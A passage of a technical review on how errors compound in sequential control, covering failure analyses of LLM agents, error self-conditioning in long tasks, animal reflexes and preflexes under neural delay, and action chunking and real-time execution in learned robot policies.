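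Wang and colleagues also had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original error typically entered about a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but no agent acted on it in 88% of those cases. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response fully removed the error. Usually the agents changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the same problem came back.

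The sample contains only failed runs, so it cannot be used to estimate how often agents recover. No human checked the annotations, though they were compared with existing labels for where each run went wrong. The results still suggest that agents more often fail to react to information than lack it. Returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule for when to stop, so a restored agent would have repeated it.

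### Errors that breed errors

An error may also make new errors more likely. Wang and colleagues cite results for a coding agent, SWE-agent, whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% after a failed edit. But failed edits are more common on hard tasks, so task difficulty could explain part of the gap.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) removed this ambiguity with a task that is equally easy at every step. Each model had a dictionary of 100 common words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model had all the knowledge it needed and did not have to plan, so the test measured only whether it could keep carrying out instructions.

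They tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. If its error rate were constant, it would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that result, far above what it was on the first turn.

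Sinha and colleagues found that the model's error rate rose as the conversation got longer. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so an earlier mistake did not automatically make later turns count as wrong.

To find out why, they rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more wrong answers, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. A likely reason is that models learn to continue a text in the same way it has been going, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another one.

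Larger models coped better with length. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but wrong answers in the history still made them worse. Sinha and colleagues tried several remedies:

| Remedy | Effect |
|---|---|
| Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering | Accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong |
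| Showing the model only the most recent turns | Much longer correct runs, but this suits only tasks that do not depend on older turns |
| Asking an ordinary model to think step by step | More steps per turn, but past errors still reduced accuracy |
| Asking the model to recheck its total at every turn | An early gain for Gemma3 that later reversed as the rechecking filled its context window; almost none for Qwen3 reasoning models |
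| Taking a majority vote over several answers | Slight improvement |

The reasoning models differed from the others in two ways, so the cause of their advantage is uncertain. They had been trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct results, and the software deleted their earlier reasoning from the history. Their reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers, and this too would have protected them from old mistakes.

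Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. When Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once, large models that answered directly could not reliably add more than about six numbers. With reasoning, GPT-5 added 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent and any one of them made the final answer wrong, GPT-5's result would imply about one error in 10,000 steps.

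Adding numbers is much simpler than most work, and a sum can in principle be split into parts that a network computes in parallel. The researchers therefore also read annotated failures from three more realistic agent tests. They judged that roughly 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, but in such tasks it is often debatable whether a step was an error.

### Reading error rates from task lengths

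The nonprofit evaluator METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. METR runs a model on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve of success against human working time, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The model's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. The horizon describes how demanding a task the model can handle, not how long the model works, since it usually finishes much faster than a person.

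Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, pointed out that METR's data fit well with a simple rule in which an agent has the same chance of failing for each minute a person would need to do the task. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens, and the 50% horizon becomes a half-life. Under this rule, an agent has a 25% chance of success on a task twice as long as the horizon and about a 6% chance on one four times as long.

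Ord dropped this view in February 2026. In Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*|

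## How animals stay stable with slow, noisy nerves

A guinea fowl running at three metres a second usually keeps going after stepping into a hidden hole as deep as 40% of its leg length. Like a learned controller, it has to keep its errors from compounding. It must do this even though its nerves carry signals far more slowly than electric cables do and its muscles never pull with exactly the intended force.

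The delays are easiest to measure in a person's arm. *Beyond Muscles Stiffness* (Crevecoeur and Scott, 2014) divides the response to a sudden push into three periods. From about 20 to 50 ms after the push, the spinal cord produces a *short-latency reflex*, a simple contraction of the stretched muscle. A *long-latency response* follows at about 50 to 100 ms, which also involves the cortex and the cerebellum and can adapt to the task. Voluntary responses start after 100 ms.

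The noise in a muscle's force grows roughly in proportion to the force. If the force varies by 2%, a pull of 10 N is off by about 0.2 N and a pull of 100 N by about 2 N, so a stronger correction adds a larger error.

### How delay limits a correction

A controller that acts on an old measurement keeps pushing after the deviation has gone. Let x(t) be the deviation at time t, and suppose the controller reduces it at a speed proportional to the deviation τ seconds earlier:

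dx/dt = −k·x(t − τ)

The constant k is the strength of the correction. With k = 10 per second, a measured deviation of 1 cm produces a correcting speed of 10 cm per second. A larger k always removes the deviation sooner if there is no delay, but a large k combined with a delay makes the deviation swing from side to side.

At the limit, x swings without growing or fading, as in x = cos(ωt). The left side of the equation is then −ω·sin(ωt), and the right side is −k·cos(ωt − ωτ), which equals −k·sin(ωt) if ωτ = π/2. The two sides match when k = ω, so the limit is kτ = π/2, or about 1.57. The swings fade if kτ is below this limit and grow if it is above. To avoid overshooting altogether, kτ must be no more than 1/e, or about 0.37.

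| Delay | Largest stable k (per second) | Largest k without overshoot (per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 ms | 52 | 12 |
| 50 ms | 31 | 7.4 |
| 100 ms | 16 | 3.7 |
| 200 ms | 7.9 | 1.8 |

These figures apply to something that stays put if left alone. They would be lower for a toppling body, because the correction also has to outpace the fall.

Mohamed Thangal, More and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of sensorimotor delays and muscle force capacity limits*, studied how delay affects a mammal that trips at full sprint and has to swing its leg forward by 30 degrees. They compared two controllers in simulated animals from 1 gram to 10 tonnes. The feedback controller continually adjusted its force using delayed measurements, and they tuned it to be as fast as possible without overshooting. The preplanned controller waited for the same initial delay, then applied full force forwards and then backwards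 at precalculated times, without checking the result. The table applies their formulas to two body sizes.

| | 1 kg animal | 70 kg animal |
|---|---|---|
| Delay in nerves and muscles | 31 ms | 76 ms |
| Time to reposition the leg with feedback | 199 ms | 485 ms |
| Time to reposition the leg with a preplanned movement | 62 ms | 172 ms |
| Time available during the stride | 148 ms | 305 ms |

Feedback was too slow at every body size. Stronger muscles would not have helped, because the controller used only a fraction of the available force to avoid overshooting. In this task and in another that required the animal to recover from a push, the feedback response took about six to eight times as long as the delay. The multiple depends on when a movement counts as finished. Mohamed Thangal and colleagues required the leg to settle within 2% of the movement's size, and tightening that threshold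 to 1% lengthened the response in the leg task by 75%.

Real animals recover from trips, so they must use something better than simple delayed feedback. The preplanned controller is an ideal case because it assumes exact knowledge of the limb and the disturbance.

### Muscles and tendons act first

An active muscle resists stretching much like a spring and damper, without waiting for a nerve signal. Biologists call this kind of mechanical response a *preflex*.

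Jindrich and Full (2002), in *Dynamic stabilization of rapid hexapedal locomotion*, looked for preflexes by mounting a tiny cannon on the backs of running cockroaches. The cannon fired a steel ball to one side, and the recoil pushed the insect the other way, giving it sideways momentum equal to about 85% of its forward momentum. The insect's sideways speed rose to 21 cm per second, almost ten times the usual maximum. On average, this speed began to drop 13 ms after the shot and was back to normal after 27 ms. The insects did not change the timing of their steps.

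The fastest reflex that had been measured in a cockroach took 14 ms, in a smaller, quicker species. In the species fitted with the cannon, a muscle needs almost 10 ms after stimulation to begin producing force, which would leave about 3 ms to sense the push and send signals through the nervous system. A reflex therefore seems unlikely, though Jindrich and Full did not record muscle activity and could not rule one out. They had to discard all but 11 of their 237 trials. Recovery also depended on grip, since cockroaches on smooth surfaces did not recover within a single step.

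Other experiments support the mechanical explanation. *Rapid recovery from an impulse perturbation to a leg in running insects*, by Dudek, Dastoor and Full, reports that an isolated cockroach hind leg starts to recover from a push within 5 ms. Georgia Tech's *How roaches run on rough terrain* (2015) summarises work in which cockroaches ran over obstacles up to three times their hip height with no detectable change in the activation of key muscles, although larger obstacles did change it.

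Engineers have used the same principle in RHex, a six-legged robot that Ramdya and Ijspeert (2023) describe in *The neuromechanics of animal locomotion*. A simple clock drives its legs in open loop, and the robot stays stable if they have the right stiffness. RHex has crossed mud, sand and dense vegetation.

In *Running over rough terrain*, Daley and colleagues (2006) trained five guinea fowl to run along a level track, then made an 8.5 cm drop in it and hid the drop under white tissue paper. In 19 runs over the hidden drop, the birds stumbled once and never fell. They did worse when they could see the drop. In 20 runs, they stumbled four times, falling twice, and stopped another six times.

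In the hidden drop, the foot reached the ground 26 ms late. *Understanding the Agility of Running Birds* (Daley, 2018) reports that one calf muscle shortened rapidly as the foot broke through the paper. The muscle's peak force during the step was 81% lower than in a normal stride, although its electrical activation was the same. *Mechanical control*, a 2026 review, adds that muscle activity changed only after the first recovery stride. The mechanics of the leg therefore altered the bird's response before any nerve signals changed.

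The birds probably did poorly with a visible drop because they were cautious. They slowed down when they first saw it, and in a later experiment well-practiced birds ran over a visible drop at high speed, much as they ran over a hidden one.

Daley warns that calling such responses "passive" is misleading, because the nervous system sets them up in advance. For example, a running bird swings its leg backwards at an intermediate speed just before landing. A faster swing would keep the load on the leg steadier over uneven ground, but the foot might miss the ground in a deep hole. A slower swing would make contact more certain but could overload the leg.

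Preflexes have limits, especially in larger movements. Crevecoeur and Scott estimate that the muscles around a human elbow are very stiff only for the first 5 degrees of movement. They pushed people's forearms farther than that and calculated that muscle mechanics supplied 22% of the peak torque when people had 600 ms to bring the arm back and 10% when they had 300 ms, so nerve signals had to supply the rest.

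Tensing opposing muscles could stiffen the joint, but it helped surprisingly late. When six people tensed their arms before the push, their average elbow movement did not differ from the untensed condition until about 85 ms after the push began. Only two of the six showed a difference within 20 ms, early enough to come from stiffness alone. Tensing also strengthened the short-latency reflex, which may account for most of the benefit.

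### Predicting where the limb is now

The nervous system can partly compensate for delay by estimating the body's present state from old signals. Suppose a signal shows that 50 ms ago the elbow was 3 degrees from its target and moving away at 100 degrees per second. If its velocity hasn't changed, the elbow is now 3 + 100 × 0.05 = 8 degrees away. A better estimate also includes the effects of muscle commands already on their way and of outside forces on the arm. Engineers often make such estimates with a *Kalman filter*, which combines a model's prediction with new measurements and gives more weight to whichever is more reliable.

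People appear to do something similar within about 60 ms. In *Priors Engaged in Long-Latency Responses to Mechanical Perturbations* (2013), Crevecoeur and Scott repeatedly pushed people's arms with a constant force, so people came to expect it. Occasionally the force started at the same level but quickly faded. For the first 60 ms, activity in one elbow muscle matched the response to a constant push. When the fading pushes came in a block, so people expected them, activity in the same muscle diverged after only 44 ms. The elbow moved the same way in both cases for more than 100 ms, so people's expectations must have shaped the correction.

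Crevecoeur and Scott (2014) tested whether such prediction was necessary. They asked 15 people to return their arm to a target within 300 ms of a push. People managed this about half the time, without much overshoot. Crevecoeur and Scott then simulated controllers with a 50 ms delay. A controller that used the delayed signals directly could return the arm in 260 ms, but it oscillated more than people did, and a little noise raised its average return time above 350 ms. A controller that estimated the present state was fast and stable, even with corrections strong enough to make the first controller unstable.

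Prediction relies on a model of the limb, which may be wrong. When the simulated arm's inertia (its resistance to being set in motion) differed by 10% from the value in the model, return times increased by more than 20%. At a difference of 15% or more, a controller without prediction did better if it had been tuned to tolerate errors. Picking up a heavy tool could easily change a robot arm's inertia by more than that.

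People can adjust their predictions with practice. Mohamed Thangal and colleagues cite experiments in which people stood in a robotic balance simulator that delayed their sensory feedback. They learned to balance with 400 ms of delay added to the natural 100 to 160 ms.

*Planning* takes longer but lets an animal prepare for a disturbance. Daley reports that birds approaching a visible obstacle adjust their movements in the step before it. They can then rely on the prepared leg to handle much of the landing.

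### Correcting only what matters

Even with a fast, accurate estimate of the body's state, the nervous system still has to select which deviations to correct. In *Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination* (2002), Todorov and Jordan proposed that it corrects only those that interfere with the task. In their theory, a controller uses feedback throughout the movement to minimise both task error and muscle effort.

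Suppose two fingers press on a plug, and the task requires a total force of 10 N. If one finger presses with 6 N and the other with 4 N, the total is right and the best controller makes no correction. A controller that corrected each finger to 5 N would use effort to remove a harmless difference. It would also add noise to both forces, which could make the total less accurate.

If the forces are 7 N and 5 N, the total is 2 N too high. If effort grows with the square of a correction, lowering each force by 1 N takes 1² + 1² = 2 units of effort, while lowering one of them by 2 N takes 4. When effort counts for very little, the best correction therefore removes almost all of the excess and leaves about 6 N and 4 N. The controller doesn't correct the difference between the fingers, so over many attempts that difference will vary more than the total. Ordinary behaviour cloning penalises harmless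 deviations like this one too.

Researchers who use the theory must choose which quantities they assume movement minimises, and a flexible choice can make the theory fit many movements after the fact. Mulla and Keir (2023) note in *Neuromuscular control* that current optimisation models do not always predict people's muscle activity correctly. Some researchers think people settle for solutions that are good enough and then keep using them out of habit.

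Mulla and Keir count more than 70 muscles in the human upper limb but only 34 rotational degrees of freedom (independent ways for the joints to turn), so different combinations of muscles can produce the same movement. This is an example of *degeneracy*, in which different structures can do the same job. Balance is another example, because the eyes, the inner ear and stretch sensors in the muscles all provide information about it. Degeneracy differs from having identical spares, which tend to fail under the same conditions. Darkness, for example, disables both eyes but not the inner ear.

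However, an animal with many solutions may not be able to switch freely between them. The muscle patterns that researchers have recorded from people occupy only a small part of what is mechanically possible.

### Fast, crude signals and slow, accurate ones

A nerve of a given thickness can hold a few thick fibres, which carry signals quickly, or many thin ones, which are slower but together can carry more information. In *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures* (2021), Nakahira, Liu and colleagues studied how a nervous system can use both. Participants steered along a winding trail in a driving game while simulated bumps disturbed the wheel, and the researchers varied the delay and precision of the steering. The total error was the sum of the errors from following the trail and from countering the bumps, which suggested two separate control loops.

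A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the advantage. Suppose bumps can push a bicycle sideways by up to 1 cm every 10 ms. A fast loop responds after 30 ms but is accurate only to 2 cm, so its error from bumps can reach 3 + 2 = 5 cm. A slow loop is accurate to 0.1 cm but responds after 200 ms, so its error from bumps can reach 20 + 0.1 = 20.1 cm. The delay does not matter for bends, because the rider can see them well in advance, so the error there is 2 cm with the fast loop and 0.1 cm with the slow one.

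The total error is up to 7 cm when the fast loop handles everything and 20.2 cm when the slow loop does. It falls to 5.1 cm when the fast loop handles bumps and the slow loop handles bends. This division works because bends give more warning than bumps. If every disturbance came without warning, the slow loop would be of little use. Nakahira and colleagues' model generalises this result, and many robots have a similar division between layers.

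### Whether animals have better parts

In *Why animals can outrun robots* (2024), Burden, Libby and colleagues asked whether animals run better because they have better components. They compared five subsystems of animals and robots, using measurements from earlier studies. The table gives their main results for runners heavier than 1 kg.

| Subsystem | Where animals do better | Where machines do better |
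|---|---|---|
| Power | Fat stores about 50 times as much usable energy per kilogram as batteries | Batteries deliver more power per kilogram |
| Frame | Greater variety of fine structure | Carbon fibre is 3 to 5 times as stiff as bone for its weight, and about 10 times as strong |
| Actuation | Muscle has 2 to 5 times the torque of a motor without gears, for its weight | Gears can close that gap; motors have at least 10 times the peak power |
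| Sensing | Humans have about 250,000 touch and stretch sensors | Strain gauges can detect far smaller changes |
| Control | Far more neurons and connections | Nerve signals take at least 1,000 times as long as signals in a network cable |

With these exceptions, engineered parts matched or beat biological ones. Burden and colleagues concluded that most of the animals' advantage must come from *integration*, meaning how well the parts work together. For example, a stiff leg and a strong motor may each be excellent but together transmit every impact to the body.

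This is an argument by elimination, so it depends on the comparison of parts being right. Animals have far more sensors and neurons than robots, and nobody knows how many of them running requires. Burden and colleagues point out that some parasitic wasps fly, feed and find hosts with fewer than 400 neurons, so a large brain may not be necessary. They also imagine a simulated runner with unbreakable limbs, ideal motors and perfect information about its own state. They suspect, but did not test, that engineers still couldn't make it as agile or robust as an animal.

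Burden and colleagues' assessment covers robots as they were in early 2024. The gap may not be the same in 2026, particularly in speed on smooth ground, where the best robots were already approaching animals of similar size. But a fast time on a road would not refute the argument about integration. Burden and colleagues define robustness as keeping range and agility when the runner or its surroundings change, so a fair test would put the same robot on loose or broken ground, add a heavy load, and disable a leg.

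### How much to copy

Many robots now learn to walk without imitating an animal's nerves or muscles. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020), Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues trained a four-legged robot's controller by reinforcement learning in simulation. The real robot then crossed mud, snow, rubble and undergrowth without using cameras. If training can find such a controller, a designer may reasonably ask why biology matters.

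Muscles are a good test of this objection because their benefits depend on the rest of the system. In *Muscles Reduce Neuronal Information Load*, Haeufle, Wochner and colleagues (2020) used reinforcement learning to train two simulated arms to point at a target, one with muscles and one with ideal motors at its joints. Both learned the task. The researchers then made the control signals coarser and less frequent until the movement failed. The arm with muscles needed at least 67.5 bits per second of commands, and the arm with motors needed 310.3. In simulated walking, muscles roughly halved the requirement.

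That saving could matter a great deal to an animal but hardly matters for a robot, because an ordinary network cable carries 10 million bits per second or more. The arm with motors needed less information when its sensor signals arrived without delay, whereas the arm with muscles needed less when it had trained with a 30 ms delay. An engineer who can shorten the delay should usually do that before building artificial muscles.

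Learned robots can use the same principles without copying the anatomy. Lee and colleagues' controller inferred the terrain from a history of joint measurements, and it adjusted a basic stepping rhythm instead of creating each movement from scratch. Both features have counterparts in animals. Ramdya and Ijspeert warn against copying more than this without a reason, since some features of animals are leftovers of evolution or serve other purposes, such as attracting mates. They recommend benchmarks that test whether controllers with a biological feature outperform ordinary ones.

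For the arm with the plug, a springy wrist is a good candidate for such a test. It could let a slightly misaligned plug slide into a bevelled socket before the policy has processed another image. But the spring would also make the plug's position less certain in free space, and if it were too soft, the arm might not be able to push the plug all the way in.

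## Choosing how often to look and which layer corrects

A robot arm can take a new image after every action, or it can act for half a second before taking the next one. Cloned policies often do better with less frequent observations, even though feedback helps correct errors. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. Policies that took a new observation at every step succeeded in 68.9% of attempts, while policies that carried out chunks of several actions between observations succeeded in 89.2%. On a harder task, hanging up a tool, chunking raised success from 28.0% to 75.2%.

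By contrast, *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* points out that robots that learn by reinforcement learning, or that plan with a model, do best when they replan as fast as they can. The explanation therefore probably involves imitation.

### Two settings

The *prediction horizon*, H, is the number of actions that the policy outputs from one observation. The *execution horizon*, s, is the number that the arm carries out before it takes another. Zhang and colleagues set out the procedure as an algorithm:

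1. During training, adjust the network until its H outputs for a recorded observation come close to the expert's next H actions.
2. On the robot, take an observation and compute H actions.
3. Carry out the first s of them without looking again.
4. Discard the rest and return to step 2.

With s = 1 the arm looks before every action, and with s = H it carries out whole chunks before looking again. A builder has to fix H before training but can change s at any time, so they can try several values without retraining. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, the choice of s could change the success rate by tens of percentage points. With human demonstrations, success usually peaked at an intermediate value of s.

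H may be best chosen in seconds. *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested the VLA π0.5 on two sets of simulated tasks with moving objects. The best H was 25 actions on a robot that acted 25 times a second and 30 on one that acted 30 times a second, which is one second in both cases.

### Letting errors fade between looks

A new observation lets the policy correct an error, but it also lets the policy make the error worse. Suppose a policy responds to an unfamiliar deviation by making it 5 times larger, while the arm by itself removes a tenth of any deviation at each step. If the policy looks at every step, the deviation grows by a factor of 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 each time. If it looks every 16 steps, the factor is 5 × 0.9^16, or about 0.93, and the deviation fades. In general, s must be greater than

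ln M / ln(1/ρ)

where M is the factor by which the policy can enlarge a deviation and ρ is the share that remains after each step. Doubling M to 10 raises the required s only from 16 to 22.

Zhang and colleagues proved a full version of this for systems that are incrementally stable without the policy. Their equivalent of M depends on how strongly the system reacts to a push and how sharply the policy's actions change with the state. Once s is large enough, the error over a whole rollout is at most a constant times the policy's error on the expert's own path, however long the task. Predicting a long chunk but carrying out only its first action does not give this protection. The proof also assumes the policy would be stable on some simulated model of the system, which need not be accurate.

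In a test of the idea on the tool-hanging task, the expert was a trained policy that had full information about the scene and always acted the same way in the same state. Policies that learned from 100 of its rollouts succeeded far more often when they carried out slightly longer chunks of actions, and the number of actions they predicted mattered less. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that is not stable by itself, chunking severely hurt performance because errors grow between observations.

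### Making up for a short memory

Most cloned policies receive only the latest one or two images, whereas people remember what they have just done. A person might pause for half a second to check their grip on the plug. Every image during the pause looks the same, so the policy can't tell how long it has lasted. If the policy makes a new decision at every step, it may keep waiting or move too soon. A chunk of actions that contains both the pause and the next movement lets the arm move on after the pause.

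*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* tests this explanation on a simulated task in which an arm screws a leg onto a table. The expert was a program that at first used only information the policy would also have, and policies trained on its demonstrations did best with s = 1. When the researchers added hidden plans, pauses and repeated attempts at alignment to the program, an intermediate s became best again. Training the policies on corrections of their own failures shifted the best s only slightly, which suggests that compounding error was a smaller influence.

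If a short memory is the problem, a longer one should make frequent looking worthwhile. The researchers tested this on a real two-armed robot that had to tip a single pill out of a bottle and slide a slip of paper into a tight plastic bag. The table gives success over 20 attempts.

| Task | Images in memory | s = 2 | s = 4 | s = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pill | 2 | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| Pill | 8 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
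| Paper | 2 | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| Paper | 8 | 85% | 70% | 55% |

Each figure is rough because there were so few attempts (the 95% interval for the 75% figure runs from 53% to 89%), but the best s fell from 8 to 2 in both tasks. At s = 2, a memory of 12 images gave worse results than a memory of 8, probably because longer inputs need more demonstrations.

A short memory can't easily explain Zhang and colleagues' result on tool-hanging, because their expert did not use memory either. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* suggests two other reasons. The policies may have had too few demonstrations, which makes compounding error worse. The expert also succeeded only about 70% of the time, and keeping only its successes could have made the data depend on history. The second reason is still a hypothesis, but the table-leg experiments support the first. With only 100 demonstrations from the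 original program, s = 4 was best, and this advantage disappeared with more demonstrations.

### Acting on old images

Chunks also reduce the number of decisions in a task, which could leave fewer opportunities for error. Lazzati and colleagues tested this with *delayed* policies, which at every step compute a single action from an image several steps old. A delayed policy makes just as many decisions as one that uses the latest image, so it should do no better if only the number of decisions matters.

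| Task | Latest image at every step | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Fitting a square nut on a peg | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
| Hanging up a tool | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

On Libero-90, a fixed delay did better than chunks. One reason may be that people respond late, since the image from 10 steps earlier predicted a demonstrator's action better than the current image did. An older image also predates the policy's latest errors, so it is more likely to resemble the demonstrations. Lazzati and colleagues proved that, in smooth systems, a delay of k steps gives the same upper bound on error growth as chunks of k actions.

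On tool-hanging, however, a fixed delay achieved only half of the improvement. The proposed explanation for the rest is *implicit ensembling*. The first action in a chunk comes from a fresh image and the tenth from an image nine steps old, so a chunked policy resembles a group of policies that each use images of a different age, and their errors partly cancel out. Choosing the image's age at random at each step should keep this benefit without chunks, and it recovered nearly all of the improvement. Training several networks separately and combining them raised success on tool-hanging further, to 87.6%.

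They repeated the comparison on a real arm with three tasks, such as putting a carrot in a bowl, and 50 attempts for each task and method. A fixed delay worked better than using the latest image but did not generally match chunking. Random delays matched or beat chunking. But all these robots acted 15 to 20 times a second. At 50 to 60 times a second, delayed policies could not match chunking, perhaps because one human decision then covers several consecutive actions.

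The results suggest that memory is not the whole explanation. Across the Libero-90 tasks, how much chunks improved success had little relation to how much old images helped predict people's actions. Lazzati and colleagues also report that policies with a full history of images usually perform very poorly, which seems to contradict the pill and paper results. The difference may be due to the amount of data, since Lazzati and colleagues had 50 demonstrations per task and the pill and paper policies had more than 500.

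### Whether errors really fade

Zhang and colleagues' theorem requires errors to fade while the arm acts without looking. Frequent looking is most useful if the policy shrinks errors when it gets a new image. Goyal injected a small error into one action and measured how it changed, and the results cast doubt on both conditions. In tool-hanging demonstrations, the error clearly doubled within 24 steps at 31.3% of points and clearly halved at only 1.4%.

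To test how new observations affect errors, Goyal ran pairs of rollouts that used the same random draws and differed only in the injected error. In all three sets of tasks, errors that clearly grew without new observations almost never clearly shrank with them.

Most of the growth came early, so an 8-action chunk may end while an error is still increasing. A longer chunk would spread the same initial growth over more steps. But the tests measured distance rather than success, so they cannot identify the best s.

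Whether commands are target positions or relative movements may also matter. If each command is a target position, the next correct command pulls the arm back and removes an earlier mistake. If each command is a relative movement, such as "2 mm left from here", a mistake shifts the rest of the path, and the error persists however long the chunk is (a = 1 in the one-line model). A builder should check which kind of command the policy outputs before relying on the theorem.

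Researchers still dispute how much each mechanism contributes, partly because their studies used different tasks, experts and amounts of data. A builder whose policy works only with long chunks can test the mechanisms by giving the policy a longer memory, running it with random delays, or collecting more demonstrations, and measuring which helps.

The best s could also change during a task. Li and colleagues tried a method that replans early when the policy's proposed actions vary widely, but it never beat the best fixed s. Measuring this variation takes extra time, and wide variation can mean that several actions are equally good, in which case a new image doesn't help. *PACE* (2026) instead replans at points in the chunk where the planned movement slows down.

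### A fast loop under a slow policy

Many robot arms have a second controller beneath the learned policy. The policy chooses a target position, and this *tracking controller* compares the target with the arm's own sensors, perhaps 1,000 times a second. It then applies a force such as

force = K × (target − position) − D × velocity

where K is the stiffness and D the damping. With a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre, a steady push of 5 newtons moves the arm 10 mm off target, and the arm returns when the push ends. Such a loop can provide the stability that Zhang and colleagues' theorem needs.

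However, the tracking loop measures only the arm. If the plug slips in the gripper or the socket moves, the loop will accurately move the gripper to the wrong place. Only a layer that receives information about the plug and socket can correct this.

### When the model is slower than the robot

A large policy may take several time steps to compute its next chunk of actions. In *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) ran π0.5 on a robot that acted every 20 ms. The model took 76 ms to produce a chunk, and the network connection added 10 to 20 ms.

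The simplest solution is for the arm to stop and wait for the next chunk. Alternatively, the computer can prepare the next chunk while the arm carries out the current one, but the new chunk's first actions are out of date by the time it is ready. The new chunk may also follow a different plan. If the old chunk was taking the arm over an obstacle and the new one goes underneath, switching suddenly jerks the arm, while averaging the two could send it into the obstacle.

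Black and colleagues' *real-time chunking* makes each new chunk continue from the old one. With H = 50, s = 25 and a delay of 6 steps, it works as follows:

1. After 25 actions, the computer takes a new image and starts on a new chunk. The old chunk has 25 actions left, which the arm continues to carry out.
2. The arm will have carried out 6 of these before the new chunk is ready, so the algorithm copies them into the new chunk as its first 6 actions.
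3. It pulls the next 19 actions towards the old plan, with a weight that falls from 0.88 for the first to 0.19 for the tenth and almost zero for the last.
4. The policy generates the final 25 actions freely, and the arm switches to the new chunk as soon as it is ready.

The method needs no retraining, but it works only with policies that produce actions by gradually refining random noise. It also increased the model's computing time from 76 to 97 ms.

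Black and colleagues compared real-time chunking with other methods on six real-world tasks for a two-armed robot, including lighting a candle with a match and plugging in a network cable. They ran 480 attempts over 28 hours of robot time. When they added 100 or 200 ms of delay, real-time chunking worked as fast as before, while the robot that waited for each chunk got steadily slower. Averaging overlapping chunks made the arms shake enough to trigger a protective stop.

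Chunks need to join smoothly, even when they are computed quickly. Li and colleagues had a real robot arm pick cubes off a conveyor belt. With s = 10, policies that stopped to wait for each chunk succeeded in 20% of attempts, while those that computed the next chunk during movement succeeded in 60 to 75%. Real-time chunking, which keeps the movement continuous, did as well as a method with a shorter delay, and the best method also kept the movement continuous. Each setting had only 15 to 20 attempts, so small differences mean little.

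### Planning with a model, and small corrections

*Model predictive control* also plans several actions ahead, but it calculates the plan while running, using an explicit model of how the system moves. At each step, the controller searches for the sequence of actions with the best predicted outcome, carries out the first action, measures the result and plans again.

Suppose the plug is 2 mm off centre, deviations grow by 10% per step, and each push can move the plug by at most 1 mm. The quickest plan is to push by 1, 1 and 0.35 mm, which should reduce the deviation to 1.2, 0.32 and then 0 mm. If the camera shows 1.5 mm after the first push instead of 1.2, the controller replans with pushes of 1 and 0.72 mm. This works well if the model is good. Black and colleagues note that the need for an explicit model and cost function makes the method difficult to use in unstructured settings. Crumpled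 laundry, for example, is hard to model.

A *residual* policy keeps the slow learned policy and adds a small learned correction to each of its actions. The correction network can be small enough to run at every step, using the latest image or touch-sensor reading. If it can change each action by up to 2 mm, it can line up a slightly misplaced plug, but it can't switch to a different socket. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* criticises several recent designs with slow and fast parts because the fast part usually receives fewer observations and depends on the slow part's output, so it can only refine the existing plan.

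### A knock halfway through a chunk

Suppose an arm acts 50 times a second with s = 25, and halfway through a chunk somebody knocks the workbench and shifts the socket by 3 mm. Each action lasts 20 ms, so 250 ms of the chunk remain. The table assumes that the policy takes 90 ms to respond, or 120 ms with real-time chunking. The last column gives the longest possible reaction time, which occurs when the knock comes just after the camera takes an image.

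| Set-up | Next image after the knock | First action based on it | Longest possible reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm waits for each chunk, s = 25 | 250 ms | 340 ms | 680 ms |
| Real-time chunking, s = 25 | 130 ms | 250 ms | 620 ms |
| Real-time chunking, s = 6 | 60 ms | 180 ms | 240 ms |
| Residual policy that answers within 20 ms | up to 20 ms | up to 40 ms | 40 ms |

An arm moving at 5 cm per second travels up to 17 mm in 340 ms but only 2 mm in 40 ms. With real-time chunking, the full correction comes somewhat later than the table shows, because the first new actions are still kept close to the old plan. A faster model alone would do little for the waiting arm. Even if the model answered instantly, the arm would take 250 ms to react, because it has to finish the chunk first.

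If the knock had moved the arm instead of the socket, the tracking loop would have started pushing the arm back within a few milliseconds in all four cases.

### Recognising a wrong setting

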